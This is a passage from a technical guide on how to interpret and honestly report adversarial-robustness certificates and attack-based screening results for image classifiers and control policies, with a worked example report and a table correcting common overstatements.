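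Pautov and colleagues use their method, CC-Cert, to report a "probabilistically certified accuracy" under random rotations and brightness changes. Their strictest setting counts an image as certified if its calculated failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰. Supporting that figure by counting failures alone would need about 30 billion random draws without a failure. CC-Cert uses 6,000 draws, so its result also depends on its assumptions about the distribution.

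One result from Pautov and colleagues shows how little such a certificate rules out. They changed the size and brightness of 500 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinarily trained model had a certificate at the 10⁻¹⁰ level for 10.4% of the images, but it labelled only 10.2% correctly at every point on a grid of such changes. If both figures cover the same images, at least one image had a certificate and was still mislabelled at some point on the grid. Such failures may be rare enough for the bound to hold, or the bound's assumptions may not have been met. Pautov and colleagues leave worst-case changes to future work.

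The failure rate that a certificate tolerates can also be quite high. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, evaluate control policies, which are programs trained to choose actions in a simulated task. They run a policy for 10,000 episodes at each noise setting, and an episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety budget. The policy gets its certificate if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence across all the settings together. With no noise and no attacker, one policy failed in 2.87% of episodes, or about one in 35, and still passed because its upper limit was 3.28%. With noise of strength 0.10 on both its observations and its actions, the same policy failed in 68% of episodes.

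That may be a reasonable acceptance test for a buyer who can only query the product, and GS and colleagues state the 5% openly. Some of their settings use perturbations chosen to cause failures instead of random noise. A pass in those settings bounds the failure rate under that particular attack, and a better attack could cause more failures. Readers who see "certified" should check whether the certificate allows a share of inputs to fail, because a certificate that does is a statement about probability, like the result of the noise sweep.

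### Wording the screening report

The screen of the retrained classifier supports a report like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

We tested whether the retrained classifier keeps its correct label under every change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, with pixel values in steps of 1/255. We could see all class scores but not the weights, and we used no substitute models. We drew 200 images at random from the test images that the classifier labels correctly and ran the ℓ2 version of Square Attack once on each, with at most 1,000 queries per image. We found misclassifications for 58 images, checked the size, true label and repeatability of each, and attach the files. We found none for the other 142 within the query budget. Robust accuracy among correctly labelled images of this kind is at most 76%, with 95% confidence, but our data give no lower limit above zero. We did not try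 longer searches, gradient attacks, larger changes, other norms, rotation or blur, or images from other sources. We report error rates under Gaussian noise separately, and they do not count for or against the claim.

The 76% is the upper confidence limit calculated earlier. The report can also include the 71% next to it, as long as the 71% is labeled the surviving fraction. Developers will most want to delete the last sentence of the third paragraph, but without it, many readers will take 76% or 71% as an estimate of how robust the classifier is.

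The same data could easily produce these three overstatements:

| Overstatement | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "The classifier has a robust accuracy of 71%." | "One search of up to 1,000 queries per image left 71% of the images unbroken. Robust accuracy may be much lower." |
| "We certified the classifier on this image up to a radius of 0.58." | "On this image, a classifier that votes over noisy copies (σ = 0.25) would keep its label within a radius of 0.58, with 95% confidence. The deployed classifier does not vote." |
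| "An attacker with 1,000 queries per image can break only 29% of images." | "Our search broke 29% of the sampled images with up to 1,000 queries each. An attacker with a better search or a substitute model may break more." |

The third statement is the most tempting because it mentions the query limit, which makes it sound careful. But the limit applied to one search method, and Suya and colleagues showed that the same attack needs far fewer queries when it has substitute models.
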